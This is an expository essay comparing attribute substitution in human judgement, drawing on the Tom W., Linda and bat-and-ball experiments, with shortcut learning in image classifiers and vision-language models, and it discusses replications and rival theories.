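# Attribute substitution in people and shortcut learning in machines

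## Judgements, heuristics and trained classifiers: the background

Attribute substitution occurs when a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one and mistakes the result for an answer to the hard one. Shortcut learning occurs in neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. The network produces correct outputs by relying on a cue that its designers did not intend it to use.

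The human example comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which describes a fictional man, Steve, as shy, helpful and tidy, with little interest in people, and asks how likely he is to be a farmer, a salesman, an airline pilot, a librarian or a physician. People rank the occupations by probability in exactly the order in which they rank them by Steve's resemblance to a typical member of each. The fact that farmers far outnumber librarians should weigh heavily in the probability ranking, even though it has no bearing on resemblance.

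For the machine example, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show how a commercial image-labelling service labelled three photographs of cows. It labelled cows on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow", and for another seaside picture the nearest label was "mammal". Three photographs only illustrate the failure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, take it as a sign that such a network uses grass to predict "cow". They also mention the reverse error, in which a network may label a lush hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep".

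### Heuristics and the errors that reveal them

In psychology, a heuristic is a mental rule of thumb that reduces a complicated assessment, such as estimating a probability, to a simpler operation. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of judging distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This rule has some validity, because more distant objects in any one scene look less sharp. But it also leads to predictable errors. People overestimate distances in haze, where objects look less sharp, and underestimate them in very clear air, where objects look sharper.

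Kahneman and Tversky built their research programme of the 1970s on inferring how people make judgements from their systematic errors. Such an error tells a researcher more about how someone reached an answer than a correct answer does, because many procedures give the correct answer and fewer give that particular error. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) recalls that he and Tversky studied errors of intuition partly for their value as diagnostic signs of the underlying mechanisms.

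Their experiment with engineers and lawyers shows how this works. Subjects read short personality sketches of people who supposedly came at random from a group of 100 professionals, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects learned that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on evidence, gives

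odds(engineer, given the sketch) = odds(engineer) × L,

where L is the number of times likelier the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. L is the same for both groups of subjects, so it cancels when one divides the first group's odds by the second's. That leaves (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7) = (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44. The odds should therefore be more than five times as high in the first group for every sketch, whatever its content. In fact the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

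Tversky and Kahneman found that subjects knew the proportions and could use them, since those who got no sketch correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. Subjects also read a sketch of "Dick", a married man of high ability whom his colleagues like, which the experimenters wrote to carry no information about his profession. With this sketch, subjects ignored the proportions and answered 0.5 in both groups. That is what one would expect if they were judging how far Dick resembled an engineer, since he resembles an engineer and a lawyer about equally.

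Some results in the programme are less clear. In another problem, students were told that a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and were asked which recorded more days on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. The small hospital did, because small samples stray further from the average. Of 95 students, 21 chose the small hospital, 21 chose the large one, and 53 said the numbers would be about the same. Judgement by resemblance predicts this, since "60 percent boys" resembles the general population equally well in either hospital, but a student who had never learned how sample size works would give the same answer. Experts provide better evidence against ignorance as the explanation. Kahneman reports that statistically sophisticated researchers showed the same insensitivity to sample size in their intuitive estimates, even though they knew the relevant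 principles thoroughly.

Tversky and Kahneman named the rule in these cases the representativeness heuristic and described two others. A person who uses the availability heuristic judges how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind. In anchoring and adjustment, a person starts from an initial number and adjusts it too little. People who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the share of United Nations members that were African countries, while people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45 percent. Although Tversky and Kahneman concentrated on errors in their 1974 article, they called the three heuristics economical and usually effective. Their usual effectiveness matters for the comparison with machines, because a rule that failed most of the time would be easy to catch.

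### Intuitive and deliberate thinking

Many psychologists explain such results by distinguishing two kinds of thinking, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West labelled System 1 and System 2. In Kahneman's description, System 1 is fast, automatic, effortless and associative, while System 2 is slow, effortful and under deliberate control. System 2 also monitors the impressions System 1 produces, but laxly. He illustrates this with a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind first, but a moment's checking shows that the answer is five cents. Even so, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. On this account, substitution happens when System 1 supplies an easily reached impression in place of the property in question, and System 2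 does not correct it.

The two systems are a model, and psychologists dispute it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman calls them "fictitious characters" and says that neither is located in any one part of the brain. A sentence about System 2 is shorthand for a description of effortful thought. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, raise a sharper objection, arguing that nobody has shown that the listed traits of consciousness, intention, efficiency and controllability cluster into two types. Five defenders of the theory, including Stanovich, had already replied that it needs no such clusters and can rest on a single defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a feature which correlates with nothing else yields no predictions, and they quote the defenders' own papers, in which the old lists of traits still appear. The dispute is older than their paper, since Evans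 and Stanovich (2013), in defending the distinction, quote an earlier critic, Osman, who held that the evidence "is consistent with single-system accounts".

Recent evidence partly supports the critics. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, gave 249 people a set of puzzles that measures the tendency to override a tempting wrong answer, and then 250 inference problems and 16 choices between gambles. High scorers on the puzzles chose more rationally. But the same mathematical model of the decision process fitted high and low scorers best, which suggests that reflective people use the same process as others, but more consistently. The inference problems and gambles contained no misleading cue, so the study doesn't show whether this also holds for problems that do, such as the bat-and-ball problem. The case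 for substitution does not depend on there being two systems. The 1974 experiments predate the labels, and any theory of the mind has to explain the engineers-and-lawyers result.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Nobody writes its decision rule by hand. Engineers collect examples, each of them a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ might be the pixels of a photograph and yᵢ the label "cow". The network computes a function f_θ, in which θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, often many millions. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from the label, and training looks for values of θ that make the average loss over n examples small:

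L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The search uses gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes whether slightly increasing each number in θ would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each number a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Supervised training repeats this step over many batches of examples. The designers' idea of a cow enters the procedure only through the examples and their labels, so if responding to grass lowers the loss, gradient descent will strengthen that response.

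Designers care about how the network handles photographs it has not yet processed, but they do not know the distribution their data come from and have only samples of it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, counts this limit among the subject's defining characteristics. Designers therefore shuffle their samples, train the network on one part and test it on the other. This is an in-distribution test, since both parts come from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches.

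### Why different rules pass the same test

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on an in-distribution test, where the positions follow the same pattern, so scores on that test can't show which rule the network has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

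Real data are rarely so tidy. In an invented test set of 500 cows and 500 camels, 490 of the cows are on grass and 490 of the camels are on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 980 of the 1,000 right, or 98 percent. A rule that goes by the animal's shape and misreads one animal in fifty also scores 98 percent. If half the cows were on sand and half the camels on grass, the background rule would drop to 50 percent, while the shape rule would stay at 98 percent. In general, the accuracies of two rules can differ by no more than the share of test items on which the rules disagree, and in an in-distribution test that share may be tiny. Even so, the test set sometimes contains evidence of which rule is in use. Here, a researcher who checked the twenty photographs with the "wrong" background would find that the background rule fails on all of them, which the overall score does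 not show.

The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines as a pattern that predicts the label during training but is irrelevant to the true label. Another example is the link between butterflies and flowers in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These correlations exist in the data, but only a test can show whether a particular network relies on them.

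Beery and colleagues ran a large test of this sort with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten locations on even days of the calendar, then tested it on pictures from odd days at the same locations and from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06 percent at the familiar locations and 41.04 percent at the new ones, though the mix of species was similar. When the researchers cropped the pictures closely around the animals and trained again, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 percent. The rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, which suggests that the background did not cause the whole gap. Lighting and camera type also change with location, so the experiment shows that the in-distribution score overstated how well the network would do elsewhere, but does not isolate the reason. *Concept Regions Matter*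 (2025), which tests 18 versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes a related problem with tests on unusual backgrounds, where a low score may come from confusion between similar-looking classes.

### Models that receive their task in words

A language model learns differently, by practising on vast amounts of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its basic task as predicting the next element of a sequence from what came before. Developers then tune it, partly on human ratings of its answers, to produce more of what raters prefer. It receives its job in words, much as the people who judged Steve did, rather than as a fixed list of labels. It can therefore, in a fairly literal sense, perform a different task from the one in the question.

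Broader training has not made spurious correlations harmless. Yang and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images, looking for errors such as "rainy" for a sunny scene in which someone holds an umbrella. They tested 15 models on 124 such cases. The best scored 37.9 percent, below the 40.7 percent expected from random guessing, while the same models scored between 64 and 85 percent on ordinary questions from the same sources. The researchers had started with 11,225 questions that one model, GPT-4o, got wrong, and kept only cases in which removing the misleading cue raised at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. The cases therefore show that many models share this failure, but give little idea of how often it occurs. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, although *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*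 (2026) describes newer work on the same weakness.

The cow classifier and the people who judged Steve each performed a substituted task, meaning a task other than the one they were set. This raises two partly independent questions. The first is whether the two phenomena share a mechanism. They may not, because the subjects who answered 0.7 and 0.3 understood the proportions and could use them, whereas a classifier that learned from cows on grass may never have had the means to tell "cow" from "cow on grass". The second is whether methods from research on human judgement can expose a substituted task in a model. Psychologists could not inspect the mind directly, so they found questions on which the easy answer and the right answer differ. Such methods might work on a network even if its reasons for taking the easy route are nothing like ours.

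## Attribute substitution and the evidence for it

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described three heuristics without defining "heuristic". Kahneman later conceded the vagueness but thought it harmless, since each of the three had an adequate definition of its own. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) supplied a general definition in *Representativeness Revisited*. A person uses a heuristic when they have to assess a target attribute of an object and substitute a related heuristic attribute that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year (the target attribute) may go by how easily quick break-ups come to mind (the heuristic attribute).

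Substitution requires three conditions. The target attribute must be hard to bring to mind, which is why nobody substitutes when giving their own date of birth. A related attribute must come to mind easily. And the person's monitoring of their own thinking must fail to correct the substitution, as it did for the students who answered "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

In the 2003 version of his lecture, Kahneman makes the third condition testable, so that it isn't just a way to explain any error after the fact. He uses "System 2 monitors System 1" as shorthand for the prediction that people will make more of these errors when something disrupts effortful thought. For example, people should get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong more often if they try to hold a list of words in memory while solving it.

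The definition excludes anchoring, one of the original three heuristics. The people who watched the wheel of fortune were still estimating the share of African countries in the United Nations. The wheel made one value of this target attribute more accessible, but did not replace it with another attribute. But the definition also covers much that the 1974 article did not, because it no longer restricts heuristics to judgements about uncertain events.

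Attribute substitution even covers some visual illusions. Kahneman uses a picture of two horses that are the same size on the page but look different because of the depth in the scene. When people have to judge the horses' size on the page (the target attribute), they report their impression of the horses' size in the three-dimensional scene (the heuristic attribute), converted into units of length. For most viewers, the three-dimensional impression of size is the only one that comes to mind, though painters and experienced photographers are better at judging size on the page.

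### Accessibility and natural assessments

The main explanation for attribute substitution is accessibility, the ease with which a thought or impression comes to mind. Kahneman illustrates accessibility with toy blocks. When the blocks are stacked in a tower, people can see its height at a glance, but not the area the blocks would cover if laid flat. The reverse is true when the blocks are laid flat. People can also see the average length of a set of lines at once, but have to work out the total length.

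The claim that people substitute a more accessible attribute is circular if "accessible" just means whichever attribute they used. Researchers therefore need to measure accessibility separately. Kahneman proposes that judgements of a less accessible attribute should take longer and should suffer more when the person is doing something else at the same time. He admits that psychology has no general theory of accessibility and no prospect of one soon. Factors known to raise accessibility include physical salience, deliberate attention, strong emotion, recent mention and long practice.

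(The availability heuristic is the special case in which accessibility itself serves as the heuristic attribute. Kahneman accepts the blame, with Tversky, for the confusing terminology.)

Some attributes are always accessible because people register them without trying. Tversky and Kahneman called these natural assessments. Kahneman and Frederick's list, which they did not claim was complete, includes size, distance, loudness, similarity, surprisingness, mood, and whether a thing is good or bad. Kahneman describes an experiment by John Bargh in which people registered whether words were good or bad even though the task did not depend on what the words meant. People had to move a lever as soon as any word appeared on a screen, half of them by pulling it towards themselves and half by pushing it away. They were relatively faster at pulling for words like "love" and at pushing for words like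 "vomit".

Kahneman's list of attributes that people assess automatically includes similarity but not probability. He thinks intuition represents uncertainty poorly. For example, people looking at an ambiguous figure see one interpretation and don't notice that another is possible. If he is right, people should be especially likely to substitute another attribute when asked about probability, and similarity is an obvious candidate.

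### Tom W. and the heuristic elicitation design

After seeing an error, a researcher can easily think of a simpler question that it would have answered correctly. To test that guess, the researcher has to measure the suspected heuristic attribute separately and check whether it predicts the judgements. Kahneman and Frederick call this a heuristic elicitation design. The model example is an experiment that goes back to *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972).

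The experimenters wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and listed nine fields of graduate study. The sketch described him as intelligent but not truly creative, fond of order and tidy systems, and lacking much feeling for other people. His writing was dull, enlivened by corny puns and flashes of science fiction. One group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each (the heuristic attribute). A second group ranked them by how likely Tom was to be studying each (the target attribute). A third group estimated how common each field was among graduate students, which gave the base rates. Because different people answered each question, no respondent could copy an answer from one question to the next.

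The experiment can distinguish the use of base rates from the use of resemblance only if the two lead to different rankings. If Tom had resembled a student in one of the most popular fields, respondents would have given much the same ranking whichever they used. The experimenters therefore wrote the sketch to fit the less popular fields. The correlation between the average resemblance rankings and the estimated base rates was −0.65, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (complete agreement).

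They also gave respondents reasons to distrust the sketch. A psychologist had supposedly written it while Tom was still at school, using personality tests of doubtful validity. A sketch like that deserves little weight, so respondents should have relied on base rates, and their probability ranking should have correlated negatively with resemblance. Instead, the correlation was 0.97. The respondents who ranked probability were psychology graduate students at major universities, whom Kahneman describes as statistically knowledgeable.

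How wrong the respondents were depends on how informative the sketch is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one field against another are the ratio of their base rates multiplied by L, where L is how many times more likely the sketch is for a student in the first field than for one in the second. In the version of the study published in 1973, respondents estimated that 7 percent of graduate students were in computer science and 20 percent in humanities and education. By those estimates, computer science is the more likely field if L exceeds 20/7, or about 2.9. Someone who trusted the sketch could sincerely believe that it does, though the experimenters' warnings make such trust hard to defend. The engineers-and-lawyers experiment avoids this problem because L cancels out. The Tom W. study instead shows, by direct measurement, that one attribute predicts people's answers about another almost perfectly.

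Most later studies of representativeness have had similar results. Kahneman reports that other tests in the heuristic elicitation design succeeded equally well. More recently, 623 people answered nine problems from a different 1972 article by Kahneman and Tversky in a preregistered experiment, whose hypotheses and analyses were fixed in advance. The original results replicated for eight of the nine problems. The Tom W. problem was not among the nine, so this supports the Tom W. experiment only indirectly, by showing that the heuristic behind it is real.

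### Linda and the conjunction rule

The best-known case involves an outright violation of logic. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents ranked eight statements about her present life, among them "Linda is a bank teller" (T) and "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" (T and F). By the rules of probability,

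P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T) ≤ P(T),

since the second factor cannot exceed 1. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No value of L can rescue a respondent here, however informative the sketch may be.

One group ranked the statements by how well they fitted Linda, and another ranked them by probability. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.99. In the first group, 85 percent ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, as did 89 percent of the second. That order is sensible as a judgment of resemblance, but as a judgment of probability it commits the conjunction fallacy.

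Critics disputed this result for decades, and in 2001 one of them, Ralph Hertwig, ran joint experiments with Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked for frequencies ("Of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?"), which Hertwig expected to remove the effect. The results for Linda favoured Kahneman in two of the three experiments, but those for a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, favoured Kahneman in only one.

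*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people, each of whom estimated only one category for each character.

| Category | Average estimate out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Linda: feminists | 58.4 |
| Linda: bank tellers | 9.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 18.8 |
| James: artists | 36.2 |
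| James: Republicans | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 15.2 |

The Linda effect replicated. The estimate for the combined category was almost twice the estimate for bank tellers alone, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The effect did not replicate in the James scenario, where the estimate for the combined category was slightly lower than for the single category, which is logically consistent.

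The result for James is hard to interpret. Substitution predicts a conjunction error only where the combined description fits the character better than the single one does. Perhaps people in 2021 did not think that James resembled a Republican artist any more than he resembled a Republican, or perhaps they did and the theory's prediction was wrong in his case. Asking another group of respondents to judge resemblance would have settled the question, but the replication had no such group.

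### Happiness, dating and liking

Kahneman accepts that if any accessible attribute can stand in for a harder one, the list of possible heuristics is endless. His main example is a study by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz, who asked students how happy they were with their life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.012 according to a passage that Econlib quotes from a later article by Kahneman and others. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Kahneman thinks the dating question evokes a feeling about one's love life, which is still in mind when students are asked about their happiness and becomes their answer.

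This evidence has held up badly. Replication Index, a blog by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports that the large replication project Many Labs 2 tested for such a question-order effect in more than 7,000 people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Many Labs 2 repeated a sister study, which asked about relationship satisfaction instead of dates, so it did not test the dating result directly. But the same explanation was given for both results. Replication Index also cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only small and inconsistent effects on reported life satisfaction. Schimmack is a critic of this line of research and is citing his own work, but the Many Labs 2 sample is large enough that its result is hard to dismiss.

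Even if the original result held up, it would be weak evidence for substitution. A correlation of 0.66 means that the number of dates accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in reported happiness (0.66² ≈ 0.44). Kahneman reasonably replies that measurement error hides a closer relationship. But a student who had just thought about dating might also have given it extra weight among several considerations, which would raise the correlation without any substitution. Kahneman concluded from these studies that people often substitute whatever attribute the situation makes accessible, but that claim now needs other support.

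The affect heuristic, which Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed, is more plausibly general. Its heuristic attribute is how much a person likes or dislikes something, which can stand in for several target attributes at once. *Heuristics Made Easy* (Shah and Oppenheimer, 2008) describes the resulting pattern, in which people who like a prospect judge its risks to be low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it do the reverse.

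Kahneman and Ilana Ritov found something similar with 37 public causes. They asked how important each issue was, how much respondents would donate, whether they supported political action, and how much moral satisfaction a contribution would bring. The answers could have differed, since donations can't help with every grave problem, but all four questions produced very similar rankings. Kahneman takes this to mean that people expressed a single feeling on four different scales. He interprets the punitive damages that jurors award in the same way, as outrage expressed in dollars. The four rankings could also agree because important causes do deserve more money and political support, and the study had no equivalent of the Tom W. sketch to make the questions have different answers.

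### Whether respondents understood the question differently

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that ordinary words such as "probability" and "and" meant different things to the participants and the experimenters. If participants took "probable" to mean something like "believable given the description", they would have answered the question as they understood it, and there would be no substitution to explain.

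The dispute about "and" is the easier one to test. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone who belongs to either group, as "doctors and nurses" usually does. That combined group is at least as large as the group of bank tellers, so giving it a higher number is not a mistake. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave some participants the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but rules out that reading. Their average answer was 19.6, against 18.8 for the plain "and", so the ambiguity made no detectable difference.

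They did not test how participants interpreted "probability", but their question about 100 people like Linda does not contain the word, and the effect still appeared. An unusual interpretation of "probability" therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have inflated the original figure of 89 percent.

Kahneman accepts the objection for some cases. People's estimates of the home team's chances in 20 basketball games correlated at 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength, but they could reasonably have understood a question about the likely winner as a question about which team is stronger. He rejects the objection for Tom W. and the horses, because educated people surely don't think probability is exactly the same as similarity, and viewers of the picture can distinguish the size of an image from the size of an animal.

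He adds that people who notice the discrepancy change or abandon their answer. In a version of the Linda problem with only the two critical statements, the error rate among statistically trained respondents dropped dramatically. If they had sincerely meant "believable" by "probable", they would have had no reason to change. The critic can answer that putting the two statements side by side hints that the experimenter wants mathematics. There is some evidence that people respond to such hints. In another study, people used base rates more when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists. Still, if a hint is enough to make people abandon their first answer, it seems more natural to say that they had answered the wrong question than that they had interpreted the question differently.

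### Averages and individuals

The correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 are between group averages. Averaging removes individual differences, so group averages can correlate almost perfectly even when individuals agree rather little. Benoît Monin and Daniel Oppenheimer addressed this problem in a 2005 paper whose title contrasts "correlated averages" with "averaged correlations".

A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Let c be the share of the variation in one person's ranking that reflects a consensus, the rest being personal. If a resemblance group and a probability group have the same consensus, then one person from each will correlate at about c, while the averages of two groups of n people will correlate at

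c / (c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.25 and n = 60, two individuals correlate at only 0.25, but the group averages correlate at 0.95.

Kahneman answers that the average rankings for Tom W. and Linda varied widely across items, which can only happen if people agree. If respondents had disagreed completely about Tom W., every field would have had an average rank near 5. The published average ranks for probability run from 2.5 for computer science to 8.0 for social science and social work. That spread implies a c of roughly 0.5, so respondents did agree, but far less than 0.97 might suggest. The resemblance rankings showed about the same level of agreement. A person judging probability therefore agreed with a person judging resemblance about as well as two people judging resemblance agreed with each other, as one would expect if both groups were doing the same thing.

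Counts of people are also useful because averaging cannot distort them. In the 1973 article, more than 95 percent of the probability group ranked computer science above humanities and education. For Linda, 85 percent of one group and 89 percent of the other ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller." If both groups represent the same population, at least 74 percent of that population would give this ranking on both questions (85 + 89 − 100 = 74). So most individuals match the group's ranking on the most important comparisons. These counts don't show how closely a person's full probability ranking matches their own judgments of resemblance. Testing that would require asking each person both questions, and the first answer might influence the second.

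Monin proposed a "warm glow" heuristic, in which people judge how familiar a face is by how much they like it. According to Shah and Oppenheimer, liking explains only a modest part of the variance in familiarity ratings, and it isn't clear whether people substitute liking for familiarity at all. Oppenheimer also worked on the warm-glow studies, so he was criticising the interpretation of his own results.

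### Substitution as one way of saving effort

Shah and Oppenheimer have a broader complaint, which is that psychologists use the word "heuristic" so loosely that it describes nearly everything. They treat attribute substitution as a narrower idea, which researchers sometimes misapply. To pin down what a heuristic is, they start from a demanding rule for making a judgement. List every relevant cue, find its value x, decide on its weight w, and add up the products:

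V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₖxₖ.

To choose among options, a person computes V for each one and picks the option with the highest V. They can reduce effort at each of the five stages by examining fewer cues, using values that are easier to retrieve or store, simplifying the weights, combining less information, or comparing fewer options. Substitution reduces effort in the first two ways, because the person relies on a few easily accessible cues. Someone who considers every cue but weights them all equally is also using a heuristic, but not substitution.

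This makes it hard to prove that people have substituted an easier question for a harder one. A researcher must show that the easier question supplies the only cue to the judgement, and that it really is easier. Shah and Oppenheimer apply these requirements to Cass Sunstein's claim that substitution pervades moral thinking. About two thirds of participants in the research Sunstein cites punished betrayals of trust. But nobody had checked whether they were answering "Is this a betrayal?" in place of "Is this immoral?", or whether the first question is any easier than the second.

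Tom W. comes close to meeting the standard on the first count. Suppose respondents had scored each field by r + λb, where r is resemblance, b is the base rate, both are on standardised scales, and λ is the weight of the base rate relative to resemblance. With r and b correlated at −0.65, the score would correlate with resemblance at

(1 − 0.65λ) / √(1 − 1.3λ + λ²).

For λ = 0.5 this is 0.87, well below the observed 0.97. For λ = 0.25 it is 0.975. The result therefore rules out roughly equal use of both cues, but respondents may have given base rates up to about a quarter of the weight they gave resemblance, so "only cue" is slightly too strong. On the second count, the evidence that similarity is easier to judge than probability comes from general work on natural assessments, not from timings in the Tom W. experiment.

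Shah and Oppenheimer still allow for substitution, but as one member of a broader class. Their framework leaves the claim about Tom W. and Linda mostly intact but weakens many of the looser applications. They also group anchoring with representativeness, because a number one has just seen is easy to access. Kahneman and Frederick's definition separates the two, since a person influenced by an anchor is still answering the right question, though poorly. Their distinction is more useful for finding substituted tasks.

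### Noise and limited recall

Other theories produce the same errors without any switch of question. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate a probability by counting instances in memory, and misread each instance with some probability d. The average estimate of an event A is then

(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d,

which pulls estimates of rare events upwards. If d is the same for every question, this formula never reverses the order of two probabilities. Individuals would make conjunction errors at random, but the average estimate for feminist bank tellers could not exceed the average for bank tellers, as it did in the replication.

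Costello and Watts also allow more noise for combined events, which can reproduce the Linda result. If 2 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 1 in 100 is a feminist bank teller, then with d = 0.08 for the single category and 0.18 for the combined one, the formula gives averages of 9.7 and 18.6. These are very close to the 9.9 and 18.8 that Chandrashekar and colleagues observed. The same amount of noise does not fit the result for James, however. With d at 0.18, the average for a combined category cannot fall below 18, even if the true share is zero, and participants gave about 15 for Republican artists. The theory would need a different amount of noise for each character and a reason for the difference. Substitution would also have to explain why James differs, but resemblance ratings would at least show whether it can.

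Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *What Comes to Mind*, offer a closer rival to attribute substitution. In their model a person does try to judge the probability, but recalls only some of the relevant cases, favouring representative ones. In a group of 100 women like Linda, 7 might be feminist bank tellers and 3 bank tellers who aren't feminists. A person who hears "bank teller" may think only of the conventional kind and count 3, but on hearing "feminist bank teller" will think of the other 7. The person then commits the conjunction fallacy while answering the question as asked, because the sample they recalled was biased.

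The heuristic elicitation design has trouble separating the limited-recall account from substitution, because if recall follows representativeness, judged probability will correlate with resemblance on either theory. The wider range of cases favours substitution, since a failure to recall other horses doesn't explain why people misjudge the size of a pictured horse. In the Linda problem, the two theories' predictions differ when something reminds people of the missing cases. On the limited-recall account, a person who has just read about feminist bank tellers should find it easier to include them among the bank tellers, and the error should shrink. In the simplified version of the problem, the two statements appeared next to each other, but Kahneman reports that the error rate among people without statistical training remained high.

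## Whether people notice that they have substituted

Kahneman and Frederick thought that people who answer an easier question usually don't realise they have done so. The Tom W. and Linda experiments can't test this, because they recorded only people's answers. Psychologists have mostly tested it with the bat-and-ball problem, where nobody disputes the right answer and almost everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer.

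### Two routes to "ten cents"

If the ball costs x dollars, the bat, at $1 more than the ball, costs x + 1. The two cost $1.10 together, so

x + (x + 1) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If two items cost T together and differ by D, the cheaper one costs (T − D)/2, so the tempting answer, T − D, is twice the right one. Slightly more than half of the Princeton and Michigan students answered wrongly, and error rates in many later samples have been much higher.

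There are two accounts of how people arrive at T − D. Wim De Neys and his colleagues suppose that people drop the words "more than the ball" and take the problem to say that the bat costs $1, which makes 10 cents the correct answer to an easier problem. On the other account, people take in the whole sentence but just subtract the smaller number from the larger, without asking what the result stands for. Kahneman and Frederick's explanation is closer to this one. In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, they wrote that $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and that 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, describes an experiment suggesting that most people get there by subtraction, though he would like to see studies that trace people's steps as they work.

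The two accounts differ in how a person could notice the error. Someone who misread the sentence has correctly solved the problem as they understood it, so they will find no fault with the answer until they reread the question. Someone who subtracted without thinking may still remember the words "more than the ball" and could find the error by checking the answer against them.

### Conflict items, control items and confidence

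To find out whether people sense the error, De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé added a second problem in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). A magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, and the magazine costs $2. How much does the banana cost? The easy answer, 90 cents, is correct, so this problem is a control item. The bat-and-ball problem is the matching conflict item, on which the easy answer is wrong. Both require much the same reading and subtraction, so a person who passes one and fails the other can't have failed through inattention or an inability to subtract. Researchers can write such pairs for many other puzzles and give them to a language model as easily as to a student.

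In the experiment, 248 students attempted both items in random order and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Only 21 percent solved the conflict item, while 98 percent solved the control item. Of those who got the conflict item wrong, 99.5 percent gave the tempting answer. These students were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control item. On De Neys's account, they had turned the conflict item into a problem like the control item, so if they had noticed nothing, the two should have felt the same.

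In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues replicated the result with 264 students at McGill University. This time 50 percent solved the conflict item, perhaps because some had met such puzzles while preparing for graduate admission tests. Those who gave the tempting answer were again less confident in it, while those who answered correctly were about equally confident on both items. Among those who erred, the type of item accounted for 23 percent of the within-person variation in confidence in the original study, and the statistics reported in the replication imply 22 percent.

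De Neys, Sofie Cromheeke and Magda Osman found the same pattern in *Biased but in Doubt*, using problems closer to the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, in which a personality sketch points one way and the base rates point the other. People solved 20 percent of these conflict items and 95 percent of the control items, and they were about 10 percent less confident on the conflict items.

### What lower confidence shows

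De Neys and his colleagues conclude that people who substitute sense that their answer is questionable. But people may be less confident on the conflict item simply because it looks harder, since it contains a comparison that the control item lacks. In *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem*, Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017) found that people's confidence depended on how difficult they thought the task was and whether they had tried to verify their answer. A person can know that a problem looked hard and that they didn't check their answer without suspecting that the answer is wrong.

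People who answered correctly showed no such drop in confidence, but this doesn't rule out awkward wording as the cause. They may have checked their answer, and a successful check would restore their confidence.

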